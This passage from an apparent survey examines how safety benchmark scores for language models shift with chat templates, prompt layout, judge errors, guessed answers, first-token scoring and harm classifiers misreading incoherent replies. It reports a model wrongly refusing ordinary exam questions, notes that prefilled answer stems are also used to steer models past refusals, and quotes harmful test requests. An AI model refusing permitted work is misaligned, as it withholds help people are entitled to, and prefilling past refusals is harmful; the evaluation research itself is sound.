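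In the template experiment, this rule works against the rise that Xie and colleagues found. A reply that fell apart without its template would have counted as a refusal and pulled the rate down. Ordinary mistakes by the judge could still have pushed it up. On 4,400 human-labelled replies, the judge recognised 93.4% of the fulfilments and 91.1% of the refusals, which means that it marked 8.9% of the refusals as fulfilments. If *f* is the true fulfilment rate, then:

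reported rate = 0.934 × *f* + 0.089 × (1 − *f*)

Correcting for the judge's usual errors gives Llama-2-7b-chat a true fulfilment rate of about 6% with the template and 42% without it, which widens the gap. Errors alone would explain the rise only if the judge had marked about 41% of the unhelpful replies as fulfilments, more than four times its measured error rate. That seems unlikely, though the error rate was measured on replies to the benchmark's original and rewritten requests, not on replies from the template experiment. The judge sometimes mistakes a neat bulleted list for fulfilment when the list does not serve the harmful purpose, and a model might write more such lists without its template.

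The flat scores are harder to interpret than the rises. Xie and colleagues call the Llama-3 models robust to a missing template, and the models may be. But a rate that stays at 0.22 could also mean that some replies broke down while about as many others changed from refusal to compliance. Telling these explanations apart would require a count of unusable replies, which the benchmark does not include.

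### The same models scored in two formats

Budathoki and colleagues provide newer evidence from a study of distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to match the token probabilities of a larger "teacher". Their students were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 3B, trained on about 11,400 harmless instructions. They trained one copy of each student on prompts in its chat template and another on prompts in the plain-text layout. They then tested the original and both copies on SORRY-Bench and on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests with its own classifier. They ran each test once with the chat template and once in plain text.

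The table gives the share of harmful requests that each original model complied with. The last two columns show the change, in percentage points, after distillation with the chat template.

| Model and test | Original, tested with template | Original, tested in plain text | Change, tested with template | Change, tested in plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 35.2% | +4.1 | +19.2 |
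| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2% | 35.4% | +27.6 | +7.1 |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.9% | +35.3 | +51.6 |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.6% | 17.8% | +8.0 | +9.8 |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 44.9% | +4.7 | +9.2 |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7% | 33.9% | +13.1 | +4.6 |

All three original models score worse on both tests when prompted in plain text. Llama's rate on HarmBench nearly triples with no change to its weights, so the robustness that Xie and colleagues reported for Llama 3 does not extend to this smaller Llama model with plain-text prompts.

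Distillation with the chat template raises the rate in every row, whichever format the tester uses. A tester could detect the weakened refusal with either format, but the size of the measured loss depends on the format. On HarmBench, Llama's loss is 27.6 points with the template and 7.1 in plain text. A developer who had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to ten points would reject the model after testing with the template but release it after testing in plain text.

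For the copies trained in plain text, the prompt format can even change whether a copy tests as safer or less safe than the original. The Qwen copy is 1.4 points safer than the original on SORRY-Bench with the chat template and 12.7 points less safe in plain text. The Llama copy is 17.6 points less safe on HarmBench with the template and 2.1 points safer in plain text. The Llama reversal depends on the copy's score of 29.8% with the template, which is doubtful because two variants of the same training scored about 12.5%.

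The study recommends distilling in plain text and then deploying with the chat template, which depends on the deployed software applying the template correctly every time. When the team tested with the template, the plain-text copies complied less often than the chat-template copies in all six comparisons. Without the template, that advantage disappeared for Qwen on both tests and for Gemma on HarmBench.

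A small mistake in a template can distort a safety score more than omitting the template. The original Qwen model complied with 17.7% of HarmBench requests with its full template, 32.1% when it received the request alone, and 48.8% when the template was missing one group of markers.

### When a hosting company builds the prompt

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released with open weights in August 2025, show how much a hosting company's software has to get right when it builds the prompt. They use a format called harmony, which has five roles, ranked to determine whose instructions prevail in a conflict. The format also divides the model's output into three channels: "analysis" for reasoning, "commentary" for most calls to outside tools, and "final" for the answer the user sees. OpenAI warns in its guide to the format that without harmony a gpt-oss model "will not work correctly".

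In one of the guide's examples, the user asks what 2 + 2 is. The model repeats the question in the analysis channel and writes "2 + 2 = 4" in the final channel. Software that ignored the channels would pass both messages to the parser, and a rule that took the first number would record 2. The same mistake could have worse consequences in a harm test. OpenAI says it did not train the model's reasoning to the same safety standards as its final answers. A harm classifier that read both channels could therefore report harmful text that no user of a correctly built service would see.

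OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* warns hosting companies that prompts in the wrong format can cause "cascading generation issues". Its compatibility test sends requests that require the model to call a tool, then checks whether the model chose the right tool and whether the service returned data in the right structure. A service passes if it has no invalid requests and scores above 90% on both the share of tasks it completes at least once in several attempts and the share it completes every time. OpenAI describes this as largely a smoke test, a quick check for major faults. For more assurance, it recommends running mathematics, science and health benchmarks and comparing the results with its own. None of these tests measures refusals, so a host could pass them all with a fault that affects only refusals.

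Results from that August show how much a model's scores can differ between hosts. Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models, ran gpt-oss-120b 32 times at each host on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. In *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, the software developer Willison (2025) reported median scores of 93.3% for most hosts, 86.7% for Groq, 83.3% for Amazon, 80.0% for Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% for CompactifAI, which specialises in heavily compressed models. By 20 August, after fixes, Azure and Groq had reached 93.3%. Amazon had fallen to 80.0%, and Google Vertex, new to the comparison, scored 83.3%.

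Azure was running an old version of the serving software that ignored the customer's choice of reasoning effort, so every request ran at medium instead of high. This differs from a missing template, although harmony does carry the setting as a line of text in the system message. Willison gives no cause for Groq's lower score and had no explanation from Amazon. The episode involved mathematics and provides no direct evidence about refusal, but it shows that a model's name is not enough to identify the system under test and that a safety score from one host may not apply at another.

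### The template setting in the LM Evaluation Harness

Researchers who run benchmarks themselves often use the LM Evaluation Harness, an open-source program that builds the prompts, runs the model and computes the scores. It adds the chat template only if the tester includes `--apply_chat_template` in the command. Without this option, the program still finishes and prints a score, with no sign in the result that the tester forgot it.

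The option also changes more than the markers. The program's guide, lm-evaluation-harness' *Chat Templates*, explains that the harness normally puts a space between the prompt and the answer but removes it when the template is on. In a few-shot test, the option also splits the worked examples into separate turns, so the model sees each example question as a user message and each example answer as its own earlier reply. A further setting turns off this splitting but keeps the template. At the default settings, comparing few-shot scores with and without the template therefore means changing both the markers and the arrangement of the examples, a complication that a zero-shot comparison avoids.

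Multiple-choice tests that compare the probabilities of the options, such as the harness's version of MMLU, need a connection that continues raw text and returns those probabilities. The harness does not support these tests through a chat connection, so testers have to use the raw-text connection and turn on the chat template. If a paper reports only a "zero-shot" score from the harness, readers can't tell which prompt the model received.

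### Punctuation and layout

The harness guide distinguishes the chat template from the prompt format, which arranges the question, the options and the request for an answer inside the turn. A tester can replace a colon with a dash, or "Answer" with "ANSWER", without changing any of the template's markers. The best-known measurements of such changes date from 2023. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues wrote rules that generate layouts with the same meaning but different separators, spacing, capitals and option labels. They compared ten random layouts on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and recorded the spread between the best and worst accuracy.

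Later papers often repeat the largest difference between prompt layouts, 76 points, which comes from a few-shot test of LLaMA-2-13B, a base model. The median spread across tasks, models and numbers of examples was 7.5 points, which is a better guide to an ordinary case but can still decide a close comparison. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the 70B version led by at least two points in one layout, the other led by at least two points in a different layout 14% of the time.

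Sclar and colleagues mostly took the valid option that the model rated most probable as its answer. Every question therefore had a readable answer, so unusable output cannot explain those spreads. When they matched the generated text instead, the spreads were larger. Some of that increase may come from replies that named no valid option, a failure that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues measured in newer models.

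These results all concern accuracy. One of the 53 tasks asks which kind of stereotype a passage contains, but a model can get that wrong without doing anything unsafe. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, also treats the results as evidence about capability and calls their extension to safety "a testable concern rather than a demonstrated effect".

That caution is right for punctuation and layout. The evidence is stronger for chat templates, because Xie et al. and Budathoki et al. directly measured compliance with harmful requests. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend that studies publish the exact template, generation settings and number of prompt variants. If reasonable changes reverse a ranking of models, they recommend reporting the reversal instead of choosing one order.

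### Less willing to refuse, or less able to tell

A model that complies with more harmful requests when its template is missing may have become less likely to refuse requests of any kind, or worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. A stricter system message may correct the first problem, but with the second it would also make the model refuse more harmless requests. SORRY-Bench cannot distinguish the two problems because all its requests are unsafe.

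Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate the two with signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study perception and memory. It needs two numbers: *H*, the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and *FA*, the share of safe requests that it refuses. From these come:

*d'* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*)

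*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*FA*)]

*z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 16% about −1. A higher *d'* means the model's refusals separate unsafe from safe requests better. A higher *c* means the model refuses less readily. The figures below are invented.

| Model | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | *d'* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
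| Starting point | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Less willing to refuse | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Less able to tell | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0.0 |

A test with only unsafe requests would give the last two models the same score. The safe requests show that one model now refuses both safe and unsafe requests less often, while the other now refuses nearly a third of the harmless questions.

Gupta and Tanwisuth kept the requests fixed and changed the system message, using eight kinds of instruction at three levels of explicitness. The unsafe requests came from HarmBench and XSTest. XSTest also supplied safe requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. All 13 models were more willing to refuse when told to refuse unsafe requests than when told to answer directly where possible. Average *c* was 0.30 with the first instruction and 0.55 with the second. A model with a *d'* of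 2.4 would refuse 82% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones at a *c* of 0.30, compared with 74% and 4% at 0.55.

The system message had much less effect on *d'*, which averaged 2.46 and 2.25 for the two kinds of message that differed most. The direction of the differences varied between models. More explicit messages lowered *c* from 0.51 to 0.36 without a reliable change in *d'*. The messages mostly changed how often the models refused and did little to improve their choice of what to refuse.

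In another SORRY-Bench result, the fulfilment rate of Llama-3-8b-instruct fell from 0.22 to 0.11 when Xie and colleagues added a system message that asked only for helpfulness. Gupta and Tanwisuth's findings suggest that the model more likely began refusing more requests in general than became better at spotting harmful ones. Some templates insert a system message by default, as Qwen's does in the first table, so leaving out the template could make a model refuse less often. No one has yet tested this, because Gupta and Tanwisuth varied the system message but not the template.

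The study used a Llama 3.1 8B judge to label the replies, and a human rater agreed with the final labels on only 72 of 105 replies from the three hosted models. Those models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered only 28 to 30 requests each in the refusal analysis, so the study supports firmer conclusions about the ten open models.

Unusable output would complicate the method further. Gupta and Tanwisuth count any reply without the refusal label as "not refused", while SORRY-Bench counts gibberish as a refusal. Suppose a fifth of the "starting point" model's replies turn into gibberish, equally often for safe and unsafe requests.

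| How the test counts gibberish | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | *d'* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As not refused | 67% | 13% | 1.6 | 0.35 |
| As refused | 87% | 33% | 1.6 | −0.35 |

Both scoring rules make the model seem worse at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, even though its readable replies are as well chosen as before. The model also seems less willing to refuse under one rule and more willing under the other. To measure how a missing template affects refusal, a tester would need to include safe requests as well as unsafe ones and count unreadable replies separately.

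## Multiple-choice safety tests: guessed answers and first-token scores

Scoring a multiple-choice safety test requires a letter for every question. Some testers pick a letter at random when they can't extract one from the model's reply. Others ignore the reply and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the option letters. Both methods can credit a model with answers it never gave.

### SafetyBench

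*SafetyBench* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2023) used random guesses. It has 11,435 questions, in Chinese and English, on offensiveness, unfairness and bias, physical health, mental health, illegal activities, ethics and morality, and privacy and property. One question describes four young people with alcohol and asks which one breaks a ban on under-age drinking.

The team tested 25 models, most of them both zero-shot and five-shot. All are now obsolete. The table gives English accuracy for some of the open models, with GPT-4 for comparison.

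| Model | Zero-shot | Five-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| WizardLM 7B | 53.6% | 53.1% |
| Llama 2 chat 7B | 58.8% | 65.2% |
| Llama 2 chat 13B | 62.7% | 67.2% |
| Vicuna 33B | 68.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen-chat 7B | 70.3% | 72.5% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 74.2% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | 88.9% | 89.0% |

Random guessing scores 36.7% overall rather than 25% because many questions have only two options. Every open model beat 36.7%, but some did no better than chance in individual categories. On offensiveness, where guessing scores 49.5%, Llama 2 scored 48.9% (7B) and 48.4% (13B) zero-shot. With five examples, the scores rose to 67.5% and 59.9%. A score near 50% on two-option questions could mean that the model couldn't judge the text, that it gave nearly every question the same answer, or that the parser couldn't read its replies and the code guessed, and the published scores fit all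 three explanations.

Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt for five models because the standard wording could produce replies that were hard to parse. For zero-shot questions in English, they told three OpenAI models and Qwen-chat 7B to state a single option first and then explain it. Qwen's five-shot English prompt ended with "Answer: (", so the model only had to supply the letter. The zero-shot Chinese prompt for ChatGLM2-lite, a hosted model, had a similar ending.

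Qwen was the only open model with its own prompt. This is a sensible way to get readable answers, but Qwen's lead over Llama 2 may partly reflect the prompt. Qwen's gain of 2.2 points with five examples may also partly reflect new instructions, because the instructions changed along with the examples.

### How guessing changes the score

When the parser could not extract a single option, the code picked one at random, so a written refusal that named no option would also become a guess. For SparkDesk, a hosted model, the team instead left a category blank where the online filter blocked questions.

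The effect of guessing on the score is simple to derive. Let *u* be the share of replies that the parser cannot read, *a* the accuracy on the readable ones, and *g* the chance that a guess is right. On *N* questions, the model gets (1 − *u*)*N* × *a* right by answering, and the code adds *uN* × *g* on average by guessing. Dividing by *N* gives:

score = (1 − *u*)*a* + *ug*

Suppose half the replies are unreadable (*u* = 0.5), the model is right on 80% of the others (*a* = 0.8), and the guesses that replace the unreadable replies are right 36% of the time. The score is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.58. Many other pairs of *u* and *a* give the same score.

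| Unreadable replies (*u*) | Accuracy on readable replies (*a*) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58% | 58% |
| 25% | 65% | 58% |
| 50% | 80% | 58% |
| 60% | 91% | 58% |
| 66% | 100% | 58% |

A model that answers every question but is often wrong therefore gets the same score as one that answers only a third of the questions, all correctly. A developer would need to retrain the first model, but the second might only need a better prompt.

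Subtracting *g* from both sides shows what the guesses do to a comparison:

score − *g* = (1 − *u*)(*a* − *g*)

Unreadable replies shrink a model's lead over chance in proportion to their number. In the example, the lead falls from 44 points to 22.

The value of *g* must also come from the questions whose replies the parser could not read, since these may differ from the rest. If the unreadable half of the replies in the example were all to two-option questions, the score would be 65%. If they were all to four-option questions, it would be 52.5%. The benchmark's overall figure of 36.7% is the right value of *g* only if unreadable replies are equally common among both kinds of question.

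Zhang and colleagues say that the code "typically" had to guess on less than 1% of questions, but they do not report *u* for each model. At that rate the rule has little effect, since it could lower a score by at most about 0.6 points.

We can also use the formula to test whether formatting explains the five-shot gains. Suppose that Llama 2 7B chose the same answers in both settings and that every five-shot reply was readable. The parser would then have had to miss about 22% of the zero-shot replies to lower the score from 65.2% to 58.8%. If the 1% figure holds for this model, the examples must have raised the score mostly by changing which options it chose.

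The figure may not hold for the models that testers run today. In the study of 36 models described earlier, EuroLLM 1.7B missed the requested format on 66.3% of TruthfulQA items. If it did the same on SafetyBench and got 80% of its readable answers right, it would score about 51%, and nearly half of that would come from guesses.

In a test of dangerous knowledge, where developers want a low score, replacing unreadable replies with random guesses can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a developer trains a model to remove its knowledge of how to carry out cyberattacks, but the training only damages its formatting. If the model can still answer 80% of the questions on a four-option test but 90% of its replies are unreadable, its score is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.25, or 30.5%. That is close to the 25% expected from guessing alone, so the model appears to have lost nearly all of that knowledge.

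### First-token scoring

First-token scoring does not use the parser. The code gives the model the question, computes the probabilities for the first token of the reply, and records the most probable permitted letter as the answer. The probabilities below are invented.

| Possible first token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.600 |
| "I" | 0.300 |
| All other words | 0.080 |
| "C" | 0.012 |
| "A" | 0.004 |
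| "D" | 0.003 |
| "B" | 0.001 |

The code records C. If it also rescales the four letters' probabilities to add up to one, C appears to have a probability of 60%, although the model would begin only about one in 80 replies with C. The actual reply might be "Sure! The answer is A" or "I can't help with that question". Because the method always returns a letter, its parse failure rate is zero whatever the model would have written.

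The method made sense for base models. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) explains that models such as GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that testers often could not interpret their output. Comparing the probabilities of the options was a way to test such a model's knowledge.

First-token scoring is also repeatable and takes little compute. The model runs once per question instead of once per token of a long reply, and the tester doesn't need a parser or a second model to read the text. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), which covers methods for making models forget unwanted knowledge, uses first-token scoring partly for its speed. Its tests include MMLU and the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge.

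The paper adds together the scores of tokens that mean the same thing, such as "A" and "a", which can change the answer. If "B" has a probability of 0.30, "A" 0.28, "a" 0.10 and "b" 0.02, then "B" is the most likely single token, but answer A has the higher total, 0.38 to 0.32.

First-token scoring requires access to a model's token probabilities, so testers use it mainly on open models. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, could apply it only partly to GPT-4o, which returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash returned no probabilities.

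The main objection to first-token scoring is that users receive the text the model generates, not the probabilities of the answer letters. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* argues that the relative probabilities of the letters are meaningful even if the model would have opened with filler, provided it follows instructions reasonably well. Whether this is true depends on the model and on what the tester wants to measure.

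### When the letter and the reply disagree

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods question by question on MMLU and 414 survey questions about public issues from OpinionQA, which is based on Pew Research Center polls. They tested three sizes of Llama 2 chat, two versions of Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B. They asked each question ten times with the options in different orders.

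To interpret the survey replies, the researchers labelled 2,070 of them by hand, trained a classifier on some and tested it on others. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 99% of the test replies, compared with 55% for a simple search for a letter followed by a full stop. The survey options included "Refused", and the researchers counted both that choice and a refusal in the model's own words as refusals.

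On the survey questions, the first-token answer differed from the written answer in up to 66.2% of cases for Llama 2 7B, compared with 13.3% for the 70B version. Refusals caused many of these mismatches. Llama 2 7B refused up to 51.4% of the questions in writing, while the 70B version refused fewer than 10%. Even if every 7B refusal caused a mismatch, about 15 of the 66 percentage points would need another cause, such as a reply that opens with "Sure" and then picks a different option.

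A refusal rarely starts with an option letter. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "As an AI model I cannot", whose first token, "As", is not a valid answer. First-token scoring ignores that token and records the permitted answer with the highest probability.

Stricter instructions reduced the mismatch in five of the six models but did not remove it. Adding a sample question to show the answer format increased the mismatch in five of the six. The sample had dummy options and ended with "Answer: C". With it, Llama 2 70B's first-token answer was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the prompt only told it to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly, so the sample had shifted the letter probabilities much more than the written answers.

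The next table gives the results on MMLU, where questions have correct answers. The figures for Gemma 7B come from Wang, Hu and colleagues.

| Model | Letter and reply disagree | Accuracy of written answers | Accuracy of first-token answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 50.8% | 30.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
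| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

Gemma ranks last under first-token scoring, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, but its written answers are better than those of the two smaller Llama models. Its first-token score is low in large part because it usually repeats the word "Answer:" before giving the letter.

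The two methods can also produce similar totals while disagreeing on many individual questions. For the older Mistral 7B, they gave different answers to 15.1% of questions, but accuracy differed by only 0.8 points because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

The clearest example relevant to safety testing is the MMLU subject "moral scenarios". Llama 2 7B refused all 895 questions in it, so its written accuracy was zero. First-token scoring still produced an answer to each one, so a report based on those answers would attribute moral judgements to a model that gave none in use. It would also miss that the model was wrongly refusing ordinary exam questions.

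Wang, Hu and colleagues also tested which kind of answer is more stable. They added typing errors to the questions, swapped words and shuffled the options, then measured the entropy of the answers. Entropy is 0 if a model always makes the same choice and 2 if it spreads its choices evenly over four options.

When the answer options were reordered, first-token answers had an entropy of 0.87 for Gemma 7B and 1.04 for Llama 2 7B, compared with 0.56 and 0.68 for written answers. Both methods gave 0.52 for the newer Mistral 7B, whose first-token and written answers usually matched. Scoring a later token to skip the usual opening words of Gemma and Llama 2 replies helped only slightly.

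The team also added the options "No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know" to each question. In the worst case, this changed nearly 70% of first-token answers but far fewer written answers. For Mistral, about a quarter of each changed. Wang, Hu and colleagues conclude that testers should read the text whenever they do not know the mismatch rate. That seems right, because measuring the rate requires reading the text anyway.

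### Newer models

Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) later repeated parts of these experiments in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*. They checked how often the most probable first token was a valid letter. They also tried starting the model's reply with an answer stem, a phrase such as "my answer is:", so that a letter should come next. The table shows their results on MMLU for four open models from 2024.

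| Model | Valid letter is the top first token | First-token accuracy | First-token accuracy with answer stem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 63.1% | 68.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7% | 76.4% | 79.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6% | 65.1% | 66.0% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 85.9% | 68.9% | 69.1% |

Llama 3.1 8B's top first token was a valid answer letter on fewer than one question in ten, yet picking the letter with the highest score gave the right answer 63.1% of the time. On the questions where the top token was not a letter, this method was right about 63% of the time for Llama and about 76% for Phi-4. Both percentages are approximate because the study's two sets of accuracy figures do not match exactly. For these models, the letter scores contain information about the correct answer even when no letter ranks first, which supports the argument in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*.

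Gemma 2 9B is a strong counterexample, scoring 33.9% without the stem and 72.1% with it. The first score badly underestimates what the model knew, and a reader who saw only that score could not tell.

The code can record a valid letter that isn't the model's answer. Cappelletti and colleagues give the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", which the code records as A.

The stem does not always help. On Moral Stories, a test of moral decisions and the closest of the 14 benchmarks to a safety test, the stem raised Phi-4's accuracy from 83.4% to 93.2% but lowered Gemma 7B's from 77.5% to 64.3%. Attackers also use the same technique to steer models past refusals, so in a safety test, a stem that produces a clean letter may remove a refusal that the tester needed to see.

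The evidence on Qwen3, a 2025 model family, comes from a less common test. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt that quoted a reading question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. The models then had to estimate how many of 100 readers would answer the question correctly after seeing only a short note about the passage. The permitted answers were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90.

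Qwen3 4B started by answering the quoted question. Its most probable first token was a letter on 118 of 120 prompts, and the five permitted numbers typically had a combined probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. The scoring code still produced a forecast by comparing the probabilities of those five numbers.

The team scored the forecasts by AUC, which here is the chance that a note that led to a right answer gets a higher forecast than one that led to a wrong answer. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Three Qwen3 models averaged 0.49 without an answer stem and 0.62 with one, which is still weak. In all nine open models the team tested with this prompt, the permitted answers typically held less than half of the probability without the stem and more than half with it. The nine included Qwen3 32B, so the problem also occurred in a larger model.

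Comparing the probabilities of answer words can be useful even when those probabilities are low. In another test, Guo and colleagues asked the Qwen3 models whether their own answers were true. The words "True" and "False" typically had a combined probability of less than one in ten million. Comparing their probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.66 on MMLU and 0.86 on a set of trivia questions. The widely used software library lm-polygraph reads only the probability of "True" by default, which gave AUCs of 0.50 and 0.47 on the same two sets.

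Guo and colleagues recommend that, before relying on such a score, testers measure how much probability the model gives the permitted answers, look at the most probable token, and read what the model goes on to write. The permitted answers must also begin with different tokens. When the team put a space before each of five numerical ratings, the ratings' share of the probability in Qwen3 4B rose from almost nothing to 99%, but the code could no longer distinguish the ratings because all five now began with the same space token.

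Neither study counted how often a first-token letter replaced a written refusal. Llama 2 7B refused far more than most of the models tested with it, so its rates are a poor guide to current models. The effect can still occur in any model that refuses some questions, but how large the effect is in current models is unknown.

### Forced choice and refusal

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Choices Become Risks* that forcing a model to choose from a list of answers can suppress refusal, and that adding an explicit option to refuse often restores it. First-token scoring cannot record a refusal unless the list includes such an option.

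A multiple-choice score is better evidence of whether a model can recognise a safe answer than of how it would respond to a request. Zhang and colleagues compared the two for six models. They rewrote 70 hard Chinese questions from SafetyBench as ordinary requests without answer options, and judged the safety of the replies by hand.

GPT-4 chose the right option 78.6% of the time and gave a safe reply to 91.4% of the open requests. For Baichuan-chat 13B, the figures were 22.9% and 75.7%. The models ranked in much the same order on both measures, with a correlation of 0.91, though six models are too few to be sure of this. Scores were much higher on the open requests because, according to Zhang and colleagues, models writing their own replies tend to avoid the unsafe content that appears in the multiple-choice options.

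## Harm classifiers and incoherent responses

A model trained on multiple-choice questions can keep giving multiple-choice answers when the prompt offers no choices. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained open models on a science quiz and then sent them dangerous requests. Many of the replies were single letters, and a harm classifier labelled many of those letters unsafe.

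The team at Canada's National Research Council was studying fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow task. Earlier studies had found that fine-tuning on harmless data can make models less likely to refuse harmful requests. The team fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B) on five datasets.

| Dataset | Content | Training examples | Average answer length |
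|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | General instructions | 12,750 | 676 tokens |
| Science10k | Science questions with reasoning | 8,500 | 339 tokens |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic with working | 7,473 | 288 tokens |
| BoolQ | True-or-false questions about a passage | 9,064 | 4 tokens |
| ARC | Multiple-choice school science | 2,201 | 1 token |

The experiment used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. It tested four LoRA settings for each model and dataset and saved a copy after each of five passes through the data, producing 400 versions.

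Every correct answer in the ARC training data is one letter, so each example makes a letter more probable as the first token of the reply. Nothing in the data shows the model when to write something else. After enough examples, the model also replies with a letter to prompts that have no answer options.

### What the classifier made of the letters

The safety test had 1,840 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, XSTest and BeaverTails. In one, the user claims to have killed a friend and asks for a guide to destroying the evidence. A version of Llama 3.1 8B tuned on BoolQ replied "FALSE". Llama Guard 3, a harm classifier from Meta that reads the request and the reply together, labelled the exchange unsafe.

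The next table gives the share of replies that Llama Guard 3 labelled unsafe. The tuned versions shown have the highest accuracy on the training task, so a developer would be most likely to use them.

| Model | Before tuning | Tuned on ARC | Tuned on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4% | 10.7% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.8% | 35.8% | 7.1% |

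The fivefold rise in unsafe ratings for Qwen3 8B after tuning on ARC, a set of school science questions, may overstate how much more dangerous the model became. Vishnubhotla and colleagues looked at the replies of one Qwen3 4B version tuned on ARC and found that most were incoherent single characters, many of which Llama Guard 3 had labeled unsafe.

The fall in Qwen3 4B's rate after tuning on BoolQ is harder to interpret. The classifier may have labeled most of the model's one-word replies as safe, or the tuning may have made the model safer. Training on arithmetic and science also lowered the rate, to 8.5% and 14.2%, which gives some support to the second explanation.

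### Perplexity

To measure coherence, the team computed the perplexity of the replies with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If GPT-2 gives the *n* tokens of a reply the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

perplexity = exp[−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*]

If GPT-2 assigns the three tokens of a reply probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the reply's perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Scrambled text has a high perplexity because GPT-2 assigns each word a low probability.

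Across the versions of Qwen3 4B, the share of replies that Llama Guard 3 labeled unsafe rose with perplexity. The team plots this relation but gives no coefficient. The high-perplexity replies they read came from versions tuned on ARC and BoolQ, so the plot may mostly show that Llama Guard 3 labeled very short answers unsafe more often.

Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of coherence. For a one-token reply, it is 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability GPT-2 assigns to the token. If GPT-2 assigns "C" a probability of 1 in 5,000 at the start of a text, the reply's perplexity is 5,000. A short but sensible "No" could also score high, because it has no later, more predictable tokens to lower the average.

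A reply that loops has the opposite problem. Suppose a model writes a ten-token phrase, in which each token has a probability of 1/50, and repeats it until the reply is 500 tokens long. GPT-2 soon predicts the repeats with a probability of, say, 0.95. The perplexity of the whole reply is then about 1.1, lower than that of good prose.

### Did the classifier mistake inability for harm?

Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that Llama Guard 3 labeled the incoherent replies unsafe when they only showed a lack of capability, and that "safe" would have been the better label. They are clearly right about the request involving destroying evidence, since the reply "FALSE" gives no help with hiding a killing.

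Other requests in the test are closer to yes-or-no questions, such as whether legal loopholes would allow the user to force someone into slavery. "True" would be a coherent but bad answer to that question. Relabelling every short reply as safe would hide such cases, so a person needs to read at least a sample of the short replies.

The reason for the classifier's errors is also uncertain. The team suspects that a dangerous request followed by a single letter is unlike anything in Llama Guard 3's training data. The reply may also be so short that the classifier's verdict depends mostly on the request. A tester could check this by pairing each of the 1,840 requests with a randomly chosen letter. If the classifier called about 49% of those pairs unsafe, the figure for Qwen3 4B would be almost no evidence about the model. The study reports no such check.

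The team's view gets some support from SafeLoRA, a variant that adjusts the added weights after training to preserve the model's safety training. It reduced the incoherence on ARC, and Qwen3 4B's harm rate fell from 48.7% to 5.8% while its ARC accuracy fell only from 86.9% to 85.9%. But SafeLoRA is designed to preserve refusals, so the harm rate would probably have fallen even if the original rise had been real.

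A model can also be both incapable and unsafe. One that answers "C" to everything has stopped refusing, but only a test that asks for full sentences would show whether it refuses or complies when writing them.

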